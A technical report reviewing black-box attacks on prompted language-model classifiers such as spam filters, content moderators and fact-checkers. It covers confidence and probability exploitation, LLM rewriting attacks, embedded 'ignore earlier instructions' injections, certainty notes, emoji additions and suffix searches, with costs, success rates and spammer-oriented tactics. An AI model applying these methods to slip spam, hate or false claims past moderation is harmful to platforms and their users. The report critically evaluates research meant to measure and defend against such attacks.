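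The StrategyQA figures are weaker evidence than the others. A model that guesses gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so a model with 60% accuracy probably got many of its correct answers by luck, and almost any edit might flip those. Changing a word in a question can also change its true answer.

Whether the stated-confidence attack saves queries depends on which average one uses. Successful attacks on Llama-3-8B's SST-2 labels took an average of 26 queries with stated confidence, 83 with SSPAttack and 171 with TextHoaxer. But most attacks failed, and the averages over all attempts were 22 for stated confidence and 11 for SSPAttack, whose failures must have ended after about three queries each. Dividing the queries per attempt by the success rate gives about 110 queries per success for stated confidence and 114 for SSPAttack. On Mistral-7B's SST-2 labels, SSPAttack needed fewer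 queries per success (94 against 130). A spammer with thousands of interchangeable messages would therefore gain little from stated confidence on these reviews, but someone who needs one particular text to get through would still prefer its higher success rate.

Each of these queries probably also involves two calls. Formento and colleagues say the method needs one call per altered text, but their procedure sends one request for the guesses and another for the confidence levels.

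GPT-4o was harder to fool. The percentages imply 100 texts per dataset. On SST-2, the attack flipped 14 of the 96 reviews that the model had classified correctly, while SSPAttack flipped 5 of 94. A stronger version, which tried up to 50 synonyms per word, covered more words and used the deletion ranking, flipped 27 of 95 and took 108 queries per success. On AG News, the stronger version succeeded 14.8% of the time and took 412 queries per success.

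A simpler version asks for one guess and a number between 0 and 1. On Llama-3-8B, its success rate was close to the full method's on SST-2 (16.7% against 19.7%) but much lower on StrategyQA (25.9% against 45.7%). Formento and colleagues suggest that a single number gives a coarser signal. Twenty guesses with five levels can reflect small changes that would not show up in one number.

The main tests were run with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, at about zero. At 0.7, the attack's success rate on Mistral-7B's AG News labels doubled to 78.4%. Part of that increase may be luck, because when the output is random, every query gives the model another chance to return a wrong label, and the search stops at the first one.

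### Changing the wording of the question

Chen, Tang and Chen (2025), in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs*, found that small changes in the wording of a request for confidence, such as asking for certainty on a scale from 0 to 100, can shift the stated confidence considerably while the label stays the same. An attacker who compares two versions of a text therefore has to word the request the same way for both.

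Their Prompt-Guided Ensemble Attack (PGEA) uses the variation. It puts one of three sentences in front of the request, each urging the model to be careful, and combines the resulting confidence scores to find the words most worth attacking. It then applies the same synonym replacement that Formento and colleagues used, along with a second kind of edit that masks part of the text and has a language model fill the gap.

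With Llama-3-8B, PGEA succeeded on 33.9% of SST-2 reviews, 36.0% of AG News items and 77.0% of StrategyQA questions. With Mistral-7B, the rates were 30.2%, 54.2% and 75.7%. All six rates are higher than those for stated confidence with synonyms alone, in one case by 36 points. But PGEA both changes the prompts and adds a new kind of edit, and the main results don't separate their effects. The new edit gives the search many more versions to try and could account for most of the gain. The paper also claims that PGEA needs fewer queries, but reports no query counts with its main results.

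The prompts may not be the reason PGEA succeeded. With Llama-3-8B, the best of the three sentences cut the calibration error on SST-2 from 0.13 to 0.07. The same sentence made Mistral-7B's calibration slightly worse on SST-2 and lowered its AUROC on StrategyQA from 0.64 to 0.54, close to chance, yet PGEA still succeeded on three quarters of Mistral-7B's StrategyQA questions. PGEA's success rate on StrategyQA also varied widely between models, at 12.4% for Gemma 2 (9B), 23.2% for Qwen2.5 (7B) and 77.0% for Llama-3-8B.

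### Where an attacker can ask

Using stated confidence requires more than label-only access, as this report uses the term. Formento and colleagues present their method as an attack that needs only the model's output, which is true for an attacker who writes the whole prompt. A spammer writes only the message and sees at most whether the post appeared. Asking for confidence inside the message doesn't solve this, because even if the model complied, the parser would discard the extra words or count the reply as an error.

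The tests also attacked a somewhat unusual classifier, which combined the 20 guesses and their confidence levels and chose the label with the highest Dirichlet mean. An attack succeeded if it changed that label, but a program that asks the same model for a single label might still classify the altered text correctly.

The method can be used on services that show users a confidence with each answer. Formento and colleagues mention medical systems that support a diagnosis, where developers are adding confidence estimates so that doctors know when to distrust the output. A fact-checking assistant that replies "probably false, 80%" would give someone writing a false claim the same kind of signal. The method can also be used on chatbots that answer free-form questions, but a user who writes both the instruction and the text is only attacking a classifier they set up themselves.

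That can still be useful as a rehearsal. A spammer who knows which model a forum uses can ask the same model for its confidence through an ordinary account, and then post the finished message. The forum's instruction will differ from the spammer's, so a message that passes the rehearsal may still fail on the forum.

Operators sometimes reveal a coarse score through how they handle posts. If a forum publishes some posts immediately, holds others for review and removes the rest, a spammer whose reworded message is held instead of removed can see that it has moved closer to being published.

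### Submitting the same text many times

If the model's output is random, an attacker can submit one text n times and count the labels. The share of "spam" replies estimates p, the probability that the model returns "spam" for that text. The standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.95 and 20 calls, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 20), or about 0.05, which is as large as the differences the attacker is looking for. If a replacement lowers the true probability of a "spam" label from 0.95 to 0.90, and the attacker makes 20 calls for each version, the new version gets fewer "spam" labels than the old one about 61% of the time, the same number 21% of the time and more 17% of the time.

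To detect this difference reliably takes far more calls. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), the number of calls for each version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

≈ 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

The stated-confidence attack tested about 22 versions of each SST-2 review. At 430 calls per version, the same search would take nearly 9,500 calls, whereas the label-only attack LBA worked with a budget of 50. Larger drops take fewer calls to detect, and about 33 are enough to tell 0.95 from 0.70. A greedy search can also succeed despite some wrong choices, so an attacker would accept less certainty than a statistician. The attack would still need many calls. Formento and colleagues found that 20 calls per text gave confidence estimates about as good as the stated levels, and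 judged the method impractical for that reason.

If a filter's decisions vary at random, a spammer has the easier option of reposting the same message until it gets through. This takes 20 attempts on average if the filter catches the message 95% of the time and each attempt is independent. An operator can prevent this by storing the first decision and reusing it for identical posts, which would also stop the spammer from estimating probabilities by counting repeated decisions.

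Counting labels over repeated calls mostly fails at temperature zero, because the model picks its most probable token each time. A text with a 95% probability of "spam" and one with 55% are both labeled "spam" on practically every call. Small variations in the computation add some randomness, but usually too little to measure.

Operators can no longer always set the temperature to zero. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, states that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit the setting. Classifiers built on these models may therefore vary more from call to call than older ones did. Collecting samples has also become less convenient. The Claude interface returns one answer per request, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* notes that newer models reject the parameter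 that used to request several answers at once, so 430 samples take 430 requests.

### Reading the probabilities

Some interfaces return the log probability of each token in the reply, which makes repeated sampling unnecessary. If the reply is "spam" with a log probability of −0.105, the model gave that token a probability of e^(−0.105), or 0.90. OpenAI's interface can list up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, so one call usually gives a score for every label if the labels begin with different tokens.

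*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much returned probabilities help an attacker, although its targets were BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, not prompted classifiers. The attack trains a small model to suggest replacement words, rewarding it when the target's probability for the true label falls, and then uses the same probabilities to choose which words to replace. On three test sets, it cut accuracy to between 0.8% and 2.0%, using an average of 13 to 16 queries per text. Four label-only attacks cut accuracy to between 1.3% and 2.9%, but they used 1,000 queries and changed several times as many words.

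According to the paper, this comparison is not fair, because the label-only attacks had less information and were allowed many more queries. The count of 13 to 16 queries also excludes those used in training. But an untrained version of the same attack, which still used the probabilities, cut accuracy to between 2.1% and 5.7% with 14 to 32 queries. Most of the reduction in queries therefore seems to come from the probabilities rather than training.

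Several of the largest providers have stopped returning these probabilities for their newest models. OpenAI does not support them for GPT-6.2. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, models in the GPT-6 family can return them only when the developer switches reasoning off, which only some of the models allow. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores the request and returns an empty field.

Google added returned probabilities to Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to see how the model makes its choices. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that requests for probabilities from two Gemini 3 models suddenly began to fail. The code in that post appears to be a prompted classifier that read the probabilities of its own answers. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs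 support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that those models also lacked the feature, although it still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
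| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a developer |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash | No, according to developers |
| Open models on the user's own computer | Yes |

The models that do return probabilities matter for classification. OpenAI recommends one of them, GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, for "focused, high-volume tasks", and screening posts is one such task. Jev also returns probabilities, and one attack uses them to build a suffix for the text.

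Even when an interface returns probabilities, they go to the account that made the request. A forum that screens posts with GPT-6 Luna can read them, but the person who wrote the post can't unless the forum passes them on. A spammer can still get probabilities by testing a post beforehand, through an account with the same provider or on a downloaded open model.

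## Using a language model to rewrite the text

An attacker can have a language model rewrite the whole message instead of replacing words one at a time. The result is usually fluent, so the attacker doesn't need to fix the wording afterwards, and one rewrite can change structure, tone and emphasis together. In the invented review with the thin plot, old jokes and charming leads, a rewrite can put the leads first and end on the old jokes. This reordering, which synonym replacement can't do, makes the review sound more negative while keeping every opinion in it.

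Larger changes reduce the number of queries. If each version has a probability p of getting a wrong label, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of n versions works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose replacing one word works 0.5% of the time and rewriting the message works 10% of the time. After eight queries, the attacker has a 4% chance of success with single replacements and a 57% chance with rewrites. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this reason for needing only ten queries per text.

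The procedure does not limit how much the text can differ from the original, so these attacks depend on a separate check that the meaning has not changed. Another language model often does this check.

### PromptAttack and its fixed list of edits

Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, had the target model write the adversarial text. Their attack, PromptAttack, gives the model a sentence with its true label and asks it to use one of nine kinds of edit to write a new sentence that means the same but would get a different label. Three kinds change characters (by adding typos, for instance), three change words, and three change the whole sentence by paraphrasing it, changing its syntax or adding a meaningless tag. The attacker tries all nine and keeps the successful version closest to the original.

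A filter discards versions that differ too much from the original text. Edits to characters and words may change at most 15% of the words, and every version needs a BERTScore of at least about 0.93. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities.

With five worked examples of each edit in the prompt, PromptAttack succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 75.2% of film-review sentences from SST-2 and on an average of 48.3% across six test sets. Whole-sentence edits worked best on the film reviews. Changing the syntax succeeded 48.9% of the time and paraphrasing 39.2%, compared with 6.4% for replacing up to two words with synonyms. But averaged over the six test sets, changing the syntax (17.0%) was barely better than changing two letters (16.6%). The task in the other five sets is to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows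 from the other, and tone probably matters less for that than for judging sentiment.

PromptAttack did much worse on later models. Sultana and colleagues ran its strongest version against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B and removed both filters, which should have made success easier. Across ten tests (five sets of texts on each model), its success rate was never above 1.15%, and in seven of them it was zero.

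They attribute this to the newer models' ability to generalise, but the texts had changed too. Sultana and colleagues used spam, hateful tweets, severely toxic comments and the most blatant false statements in their dataset, most of which the models classified very accurately. A typo that changes how a model classifies a mixed film review is unlikely to make it classify an obvious insult as harmless. PromptAttack's failure on these texts therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have resisted it on the film reviews.

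### Dynamic Deceptor and Static Deceptor

Sultana and colleagues replaced the fixed list of edits with instructions written for each text. In their main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, one language model plays four roles, each with its own prompt:

1. The reasoning model receives the text and the label that the target model returned, and explains what in the text probably led to that label.
2. An instruction writer turns the explanation into directions for changing this particular text.
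3. A rewriter follows the directions.
4. A similarity checker scores how close the rewrite is to the original in meaning, from 1 to 10.

The attacker then submits the rewrite to the target model. If the label is wrong and the similarity score is high enough, the attack ends. Otherwise, the reasoning model explains the label for the failed rewrite, and the instruction writer uses that explanation and the similarity score to revise the directions. The attack stops after eight unsuccessful rounds.

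For the invented parcel message from earlier, the reasoning model might identify the demand for money and the pressure to act today. The instruction writer could then produce an instruction to make the tone calmer. If the filter still returned "spam", the reasoning model would next analyze the calmer version, where the demand for money might be the main remaining sign of spam.

The explanation partly makes up for the missing graded signal by suggesting which parts of the text matter. It requires no queries to the target because it comes from the attacker's own model. It is still a guess, since the reasoning model is given only a text and a label and has no access to the target's internal workings, even when both are GPT-4o.

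Static Deceptor drops the first two roles. After each failure, the rewriter's only feedback is whether the label changed and whether the meaning was close enough, and it has to choose what to try next on its own.

Sultana and colleagues sampled 100 texts for each task, and 300 for a second spam dataset, then attacked the ones the target model had classified correctly. The same model was both attacker and target in these tests.

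| Texts | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic | Llama-3-70B, Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.51% | 25.25% | 63.54% | 73.96% |
| Second spam dataset | 47.36% | 44.06% | 61.28% | 75.42% |
| Hate speech | 96.81% | 92.00% | 98.88% | 89.66% |
| Toxic comments | 75.00% | 75.00% | 86.00% | 60.00% |
| False political statements | 65.48% | 63.10% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

On GPT-4o, the explanations made a clear difference only for SMS spam, where Dynamic Deceptor got 51 of 99 messages through and Static Deceptor got 25. On the other four sets, the two methods differed by 0 to 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. On Llama-3-70B, Static Deceptor did better on both spam datasets, but many of its rewrites had shrunk to fragments of the original message.

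The 100% success rate on false political statements is less impressive than it looks. Llama-3-70B labelled only 69% of those statements as false before any attack, so its confidence was probably low on many of the rest.

Dynamic Deceptor cost an average of 7.0 cents per text with GPT-4o, and Static Deceptor cost 1.5 cents. If SMS messages cost about the average, each spam message that got through cost about 14 cents with Dynamic Deceptor and 6 cents with Static Deceptor. A spammer with plenty of interchangeable messages would choose the simpler Static Deceptor, even on the one task where it succeeded half as often. Many attacks also succeeded in the first round, before any feedback.

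### When the attacker uses a different model

A spammer may not know which model a filter runs on. Sultana and colleagues tested this situation by having GPT-4o play all four attacking roles against Llama-3-70B, with only Llama's labels as feedback. Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on 53.1% of SMS spam, 47.8% of the second spam dataset, 93.1% of hate speech, 53.0% of toxic comments and 60.9% of false political statements. The attacker evidently doesn't need the target model to explain its decisions.

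Except on toxic comments, these rates are within five points of GPT-4o's rates against itself. Sultana and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on how well the attacking model writes. The other half of the comparison doesn't fit that conclusion, because Llama-3-70B, presumably the weaker writer, had a higher success rate against itself on all five sets.

The similarity check is a more likely explanation. Each model scored its own rewrites, and the minimum score was 7 out of 10 for GPT-4o but 6 for Llama-3-70B, which often gave high scores to poor rewrites. Raising Llama's threshold to 7 cut its success rate on SMS spam from 63.5% to 40.6%, below GPT-4o's 53.1%. The model chosen to score the rewrites can therefore affect the success rate as much as the model that writes them.

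### How much the feedback adds

Bethany and colleagues tested rewriting on fact-checking systems that return only "true" or "false". *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, a 2026 version of the study, reports the same success rates with more analysis. The attack uses two copies of GPT-4o. One rewrites the claim, and the other revises the first copy's instructions based on the failed attempts. The attack is limited to ten queries per claim.

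A rewrite counts as a success only if the system mislabels it and it passes four checks. Two are similarity scores with fixed thresholds. For the other two, GPT-4o judges whether the central claim is unchanged, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether the text is coherent.

The researchers used 500 political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They compared three versions of the attack. In the first, the rewriter's instructions never changed. In the second, the second copy of GPT-4o revised the instructions after seeing the latest attempt, and in the third, it did so after seeing all previous attempts. Four word-level attacks served as baselines, and the table gives the best of the four for each system.

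| System | Best word-level attack | Rewriting alone | Feedback from latest attempt | Feedback from all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.16% | 14.55% | 18.14% | 19.95% |
| ICL (Google search and Qwen2-VL-72B) | 3.90% | 20.11% | 25.00% | 30.35% |
| Verifact (Google search and GPT-4o-mini) | 2.18% | 35.92% | 39.56% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster (older system) | 26.56% | 95.02% | 93.05% | 97.02% |

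Most of the success came from rewriting without feedback, which also had ten tries per claim. Revising the instructions after every failure added 10.2 points on ICL, 5.4 on Perplexity, 4.4 on Verifact and 2.0 on ClaimBuster. The gain on ICL is too large to be chance, but the gain on Verifact could be, since it comes from one run on about 412 claims. Perplexity was the most robust system but gained only about half as much as ICL, which does not fit the 2026 paper's statement that feedback helps most against the most robust systems.

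With feedback from all attempts, 60% to 75% of the eventual successes came within four tries. If every claim were equally easy to get past a system, the first four of ten tries would have produced only about 45% of the successes on the three newer systems. Some claims must therefore be much easier than others, and once those have gone through, further tries add little. Going beyond ten queries would gain less than two points, according to an estimate in the 2026 paper. Sultana and colleagues similarly found that different attacks tended to succeed on the same texts.

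The two-agent attack cost $0.30 to $0.50 per claim, or about $1.50 to $2.50 for each claim that got past Perplexity. This is far more than the Deceptor attacks cost, but still cheap for someone who needs one particular claim to pass.

### Why the word-level comparison is uneven

The gap between rewriting and word-level attacks looks very large, but the two kinds of attack had different information. Word-level attacks need probabilities, which the fact-checking systems don't return, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a surrogate, a small classifier they had fine-tuned on similar political statements, and then tried the results on the real systems. The rewriting attack used the real systems' answers directly. The researchers call this "not an entirely fair comparison" and, in the 2026 version, "structurally asymmetric".

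The result for rewriting alone can't support the 2026 version's claim that most of the gap comes from rewriting and not from better access, because that method also had direct access. It tested each rewrite on the real system and stopped when one worked. A label-only word search such as LBA or HQA-Attack, run on the same systems, would be a fairer baseline, although ten queries would barely cover its random start.

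*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) offers a more even comparison, though on classifiers fine-tuned for the task. None of the attacks in its basic test used feedback. On short claims about facts in Wikipedia, a BERT-type classifier that saw only the claim was right 81.4% of the time. Replacing about a tenth of the words with random synonyms cut this to 75.5%, and having a language model simply paraphrase the claim was no more effective, cutting it to 75.7%.

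Rewriting claims to make them persuasive lowered accuracy more. Leite and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite each claim with 15 persuasion techniques, such as appealing to popular opinion or making the wording vaguer. Accuracy fell to 68.2% on average across the techniques. A fluent rewrite seems to help the attacker mainly when it also changes how the claim comes across.

### Systems that look up evidence

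A fact-checking system does more than a bare prompted classifier. In the notation used earlier, it is roughly

f(x) = parse(LLM(instruction + E(x) + x))

Here E(x) is the evidence that the system finds by using the text as a search query. A rewrite can therefore cause an error either by changing how the model judges the claim or by leading the search to the wrong evidence. A spam filter that sees only the message has no search to mislead, but it also lacks outside evidence that could contradict the wording.

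Leite and colleagues measured the two effects separately. When the classifier saw only the claim, an average of 30.6% of rewritten false claims passed as true. When it also received the correct evidence, only 7.0% did. But the evidence also raised the share of rewritten true claims wrongly labelled false from 21.7% to 39.2%, perhaps because the new wording no longer matched the evidence closely enough.

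In practice, the system has to find the evidence first. Leite and colleagues measured how much of the correct evidence a standard keyword search returned in its top five results. Persuasive rewriting reduced this share by 17 points, and random typos reduced it by 11. A search based on embeddings lost only 8 points.

An attacker who can pick the best of the 15 versions succeeds far more often. When Leite and colleagues chose the version with the highest probability of a wrong label, false claims passed 99.6% of the time without evidence and 75.9% with it. Labels alone would be enough for this attack, although they describe it as one that uses the classifier's probabilities. The highest-probability version gets a wrong label exactly when at least one of the 15 does, so an attacker could submit them one by one and reach the same success rate in at most 15 queries. The highest figures are also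 the least certain, because this selection favours versions whose meaning has changed.

The 97% success rate against ClaimBuster mostly reflects failed searches. ClaimBuster matches claims by their wording, so it often returned "not enough information" when the wording changed. Bethany and colleagues counted that verdict as an error because the claims were checkable. For someone spreading a false claim, "not enough information" is better than "false", but it doesn't confirm the claim.

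The three newer systems all search the web, and they resisted the attack much better. The 2026 paper links their differences to how each system searches, how closely it ties the search to the judgement, and its original accuracy. Four systems are too few to separate these causes. The 20% to 40% success rates also don't show how often the attack would succeed against a prompted classifier with no search. Dynamic Deceptor, which also used GPT-4o to rewrite political statements, succeeded on 65% of them against GPT-4o without search, although its similarity checks and choice of statements were different.

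### One strategy for many posts

The attacks described so far start afresh with each text. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead look for instructions that work on a whole group of similar posts. They collected 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms and sorted them into 229 groups by meaning. All the posts had got past the platforms' moderation until users reported them.

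For each group, the open model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rewrites the posts according to a shared strategy, and the moderator (the target model) judges the results. DeepSeek then reviews the failures and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher. The score for a strategy s on a group X is

Score(s; X) = (1/|X|) × Σ b(x) × c(x)

For each post x, b(x) is 1 if the rewrite gets past the moderator and 0 if it doesn't, and c(x) measures how clearly the harmful intent still comes through. A rewrite that passes because it has become harmless adds nothing. The procedure runs for twelve rounds. If the moderator judges every post in every round, that takes 12 queries per post, or about 260 for an average group of about 22 posts. The attacker can then reuse the strategy on new posts of the same kind.

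The targets included much newer models than GPT-4o. After twelve rounds, 73.1% of rewritten posts got past GPT-5.5 with their intent still recognisable. The rate was 73.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the average over seven large models was 80.3%. For three small open models it was about 91%, and fine-tuning them on real moderation data made almost no difference.

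These rates count every post, including any that the moderator would have missed without a rewrite, so they are not attack success rates in the sense used so far. There may have been quite a few such posts, since people had already worded them to evade moderation. The results show that newer models still miss a large share of these posts, but not how much of that is due to the rewriting.

Abuse was the hardest category for Jian and colleagues' attack on average. Only 46.8% of abusive posts got past GPT-5.5, compared with 97.7% of posts about gambling and fraud. In contrast, Sultana and colleagues found that hate speech was the easiest category for Dynamic Deceptor against GPT-4o, at 96.8%. The two studies used different languages, models and posts, and they also treated harmful intent differently. Jian and colleagues did not count a rewrite as a success if it had lost the harmful intent.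 Sultana and colleagues required only general similarity to the original and noticed that many of their rewrites had become less aggressive, so some of the tweets that got past GPT-4o had probably stopped being hateful.

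## Adding instructions, emoji or suffixes to the text

An attacker can also add something to the message without changing the original text. The spammer's offer and link stay unchanged, and the same addition may work on many messages. The main drawback is that recipients see the addition too, unless the spammer can hide it, for example in an HTML comment.

Some additions exploit a weakness that conventional trained classifiers don't have. A prompted classifier receives the operator's instruction and the text to be classified as a single sequence of tokens, so it can take a spammer's sentence ordering it to answer "not spam" as part of its task. Special tokens mark where the system message ends and the user's message begins, but the model treats the words after them differently only because it was trained to. A BERT classifier trained to detect spam receives no instruction, so that sentence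 is only more text to classify.

An attacker can embed an instruction meant to redefine the task, for example by telling the model to ignore the operator's question and give a particular answer. Other additions, such as a row of emoji or a string of words that means little to a person, shift the model's decision without giving an instruction. An operator's warning not to follow instructions in the text should therefore help only against embedded instructions.

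### One embedded instruction, two models

Sultana and colleagues compared their rewriting attacks with CombinedAttack, which embeds an instruction in the text and involves no search. It adds a fake answer, so that the original task looks finished, and then tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give a different label. The researchers used the text's true label as the fake answer to make it more believable.

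| Texts | Success on Llama-3-70B | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 38.14% | 0% |
| Second spam dataset | 67.34% | 0.69% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 2.15% |
| Toxic comments | 44.00% | 0% |
| False political statements | 100% | 5.81% |

On hate speech, the attack worked on every tweet that Llama-3-70B had classified correctly, but on only 2 of 93 with GPT-4o.

Sultana and colleagues explain the gap between the two models by OpenAI's training of GPT-4o to rank system instructions above user text. The results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the models come from different developers and differ in much besides this training. GPT-4o may instead have learned to recognise the attack, since researchers had described injections of this kind in 2022. The attack is easy to recognise, as a simple detector built on a language model caught every case without a false alarm.

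Embedded instructions also seem to work more often on tasks where the model is less accurate to begin with. They succeeded against GPT-4o most often on the political statements, where its accuracy on unaltered texts was lowest (87%), then on hate speech (93%) and the second spam dataset (95%). They never succeeded on the two tasks where its accuracy was 99% or higher. That pattern rests on about nine texts, but against Llama-3-70B, too, the instructions succeeded every time on the two tasks where it was least accurate. They may work partly by changing decisions that were already close.

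A better test of the explanation keeps the model fixed and moves only the operator's instruction. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, using GPT-6 Luna to sort news articles into four topics. Under the operator's rules, everything between two markers was data, and the model was not to follow instructions found there. When the rules came after the question, a note added to the article produced the attacker's chosen label 33% of the time. When the same rules, word for word, were in the system message, the rate fell to 3%. This is good evidence that ranking matters, at least for GPT-6 Luna, although moving the rules may also have changed the order in which the model read them.

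### Naming the wrong label

The simplest embedded instruction tells the model which label to give. In *Semantics as a Shield*, Li and Shan (2025) took 200 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and added a sentence to the end of each telling the classifier to assign the opposite label. The first version of the paper calls such sentences "class-directive injections" because they exploit knowledge of the label set.

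GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 47.5%, so at least 91 of the 186 reviews it had classified correctly must have flipped, an attack success rate of at least 49%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 85.0%. The other seven models, versions of GPT-4o-mini, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, lost between 5.5 and 23 percentage points.

These results don't fit the ranking explanation well. GPT-5 is a newer model from the same company, so it should have resisted at least as well as GPT-4o. The operator's instruction and the review may have been in the same message, where neither outranks the other. A model that follows instructions more closely might then also follow the attacker's more closely. Nobody can check this because the prompts, message boundaries and logs are lost, and Li and Shan cannot verify which models ran. They also tested whether replacing the labels with other words protects the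 classifier, and the results were mixed.

An attacker can word the added text as information about the article instead of as an order. Yao and colleagues tested two such notes on news articles. The plain version states that editors have already verified the article's category and names a wrong one. The second version also calls the label certain and asks for full probability. The table shows how often each version produced the attacker's label when the operator's prompt contained no protective rules.

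| Model | Plain note | Note with claim of certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 100% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 100% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 75% |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 16% |

The first three are general language models, and the other two are typed decision models. The rates cover about 385 articles per model, including some that the model had already misclassified, but this can make little difference where the rate is 100%. The attack also works without the request for full probability. On a separate set of articles, just stating that the label was certain raised the success rate on the three general models from 23–60% to 79–88%.

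These notes need neither scores nor queries. They still succeeded more often on the three general models than any word-level search described earlier did on a prompted classifier, although the models and texts differed. The attacker must know or guess the categories but apparently not the reply format, since the notes named the category in ordinary words while Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash had to answer with the letter of an option. A spam filter's categories are easy to guess, so not knowing the operator's exact question is probably only a small obstacle there.

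### Emoji around unchanged words

*Emoti-Attack* (Zhang, 2025) adds emoji sequences before and after a text without changing its words. A generator trained in two phases chooses emoji that match the text's sentiment. The generator's training objective uses the target model's probabilities, so the attack is not label-only. The reported success rates are between 75% and 95% on five models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an experimental Gemini model.

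The perturbation rate is zero by the usual measure, because no word has changed. But emoji carry meaning, and a single face at the end of a compliment can make it sarcastic. Zhang does not report having human readers check that the texts kept their true labels. One of the datasets is about emoji use, so adding emoji there could easily change the correct answer. Zhang also does not compare the results with those from randomly chosen emoji, so it is unclear how much the trained generator contributes. The results show that emoji can change a model's label, but the share of real errors among the successes could be well below 75%.

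### Searching for a suffix that flips Jev

Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, is less exposed to embedded instructions because it receives the developer's question and the content to be judged in separate fields. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) first tried common injections on it, including orders to output the wrong label, orders to ignore earlier instructions, the same order repeated 30 times, and a forged answer in Jev's format. None changed a correct decision in 10,240 paired tests, each comparing an email with and without the injection. The forged answer moved the average probability of the correct label by no more than 0.004.

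The tests were less varied than their number suggests, because all of them asked whether an email mentions a machine learning course and each repeat counts as a separate test. One group of 1,920 tests used only 40 emails, pairing each with four injections and four forms of the question and sending each combination three times. Still, five common injections also failed in all 1,620 attempts on 11 other datasets.

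The notes in the table above did change some of Jev's decisions. The choice of texts probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. For most of their datasets, Liu and colleagues kept only texts that Jev classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8, while Yao and colleagues included articles that Jev was unsure about or got wrong. When Yao and colleagues tried fifteen injected texts on 200 articles, all 216 successes against Jev came from 34 of the articles. The two studies also used slightly different versions of Jev.

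After the common injections failed, Liu and colleagues searched for suffixes, which are short texts added to the end of a document:

1. Add a short starting text to the document and read Jev's probability for the wrong answer.
2. Make 64 new suffixes by editing the best ones found so far. The edits insert, delete, replace or swap words from a list of about 110, or add random characters.
3. Query Jev with each new suffix, keep the best 16 of the old and new ones, and return to step 2.
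4. When the probability of the wrong answer passes 0.5, send the suffix three more times. If at least two of these queries also give the wrong answer, remove any words that turn out to be unnecessary.

A suffix can have at most 32 tokens and can't contain words related to the subject of the question. If the question is whether a news item is about sports, for example, the suffix can't include "team" or "league". This rule is meant to keep the correct answer the same, but it can't guarantee that for film reviews, where any added words may change the sentiment. The totals therefore exclude film reviews.

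Until a suffix flips the answer, the search ranks it mainly by

score = P(wrong answer) − 0.0025 × number of tokens.

A 10-token suffix that gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.30 scores 0.275, while a 20-token suffix that gives it a probability of 0.31 scores only 0.26. Word edits take almost no time, unlike having a language model write each candidate. On emails, a search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes and cost about ten cents.

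The main test used 20 documents from each of nine datasets. The search changed the label of 58 of these 180 documents (32%), with success rates ranging from 5% on encyclopedia entries to 65% on short questions. Half of the successful searches needed more than 1,380 queries. The number of successes was still rising at the query limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more.

### One suffix for many documents

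Liu and colleagues searched for one suffix that would work across each dataset, trying up to 5,000 candidates and scoring each by its average effect on ten documents. The best suffixes flipped 114 of 264 documents not used in the search (43%), while a neutral note flipped none. On the encyclopedia entries, the shared suffix flipped 63%, compared with 5% when each document had its own search. The larger search budget may account for part of this difference. On two datasets, the shared suffix flipped only 10%.

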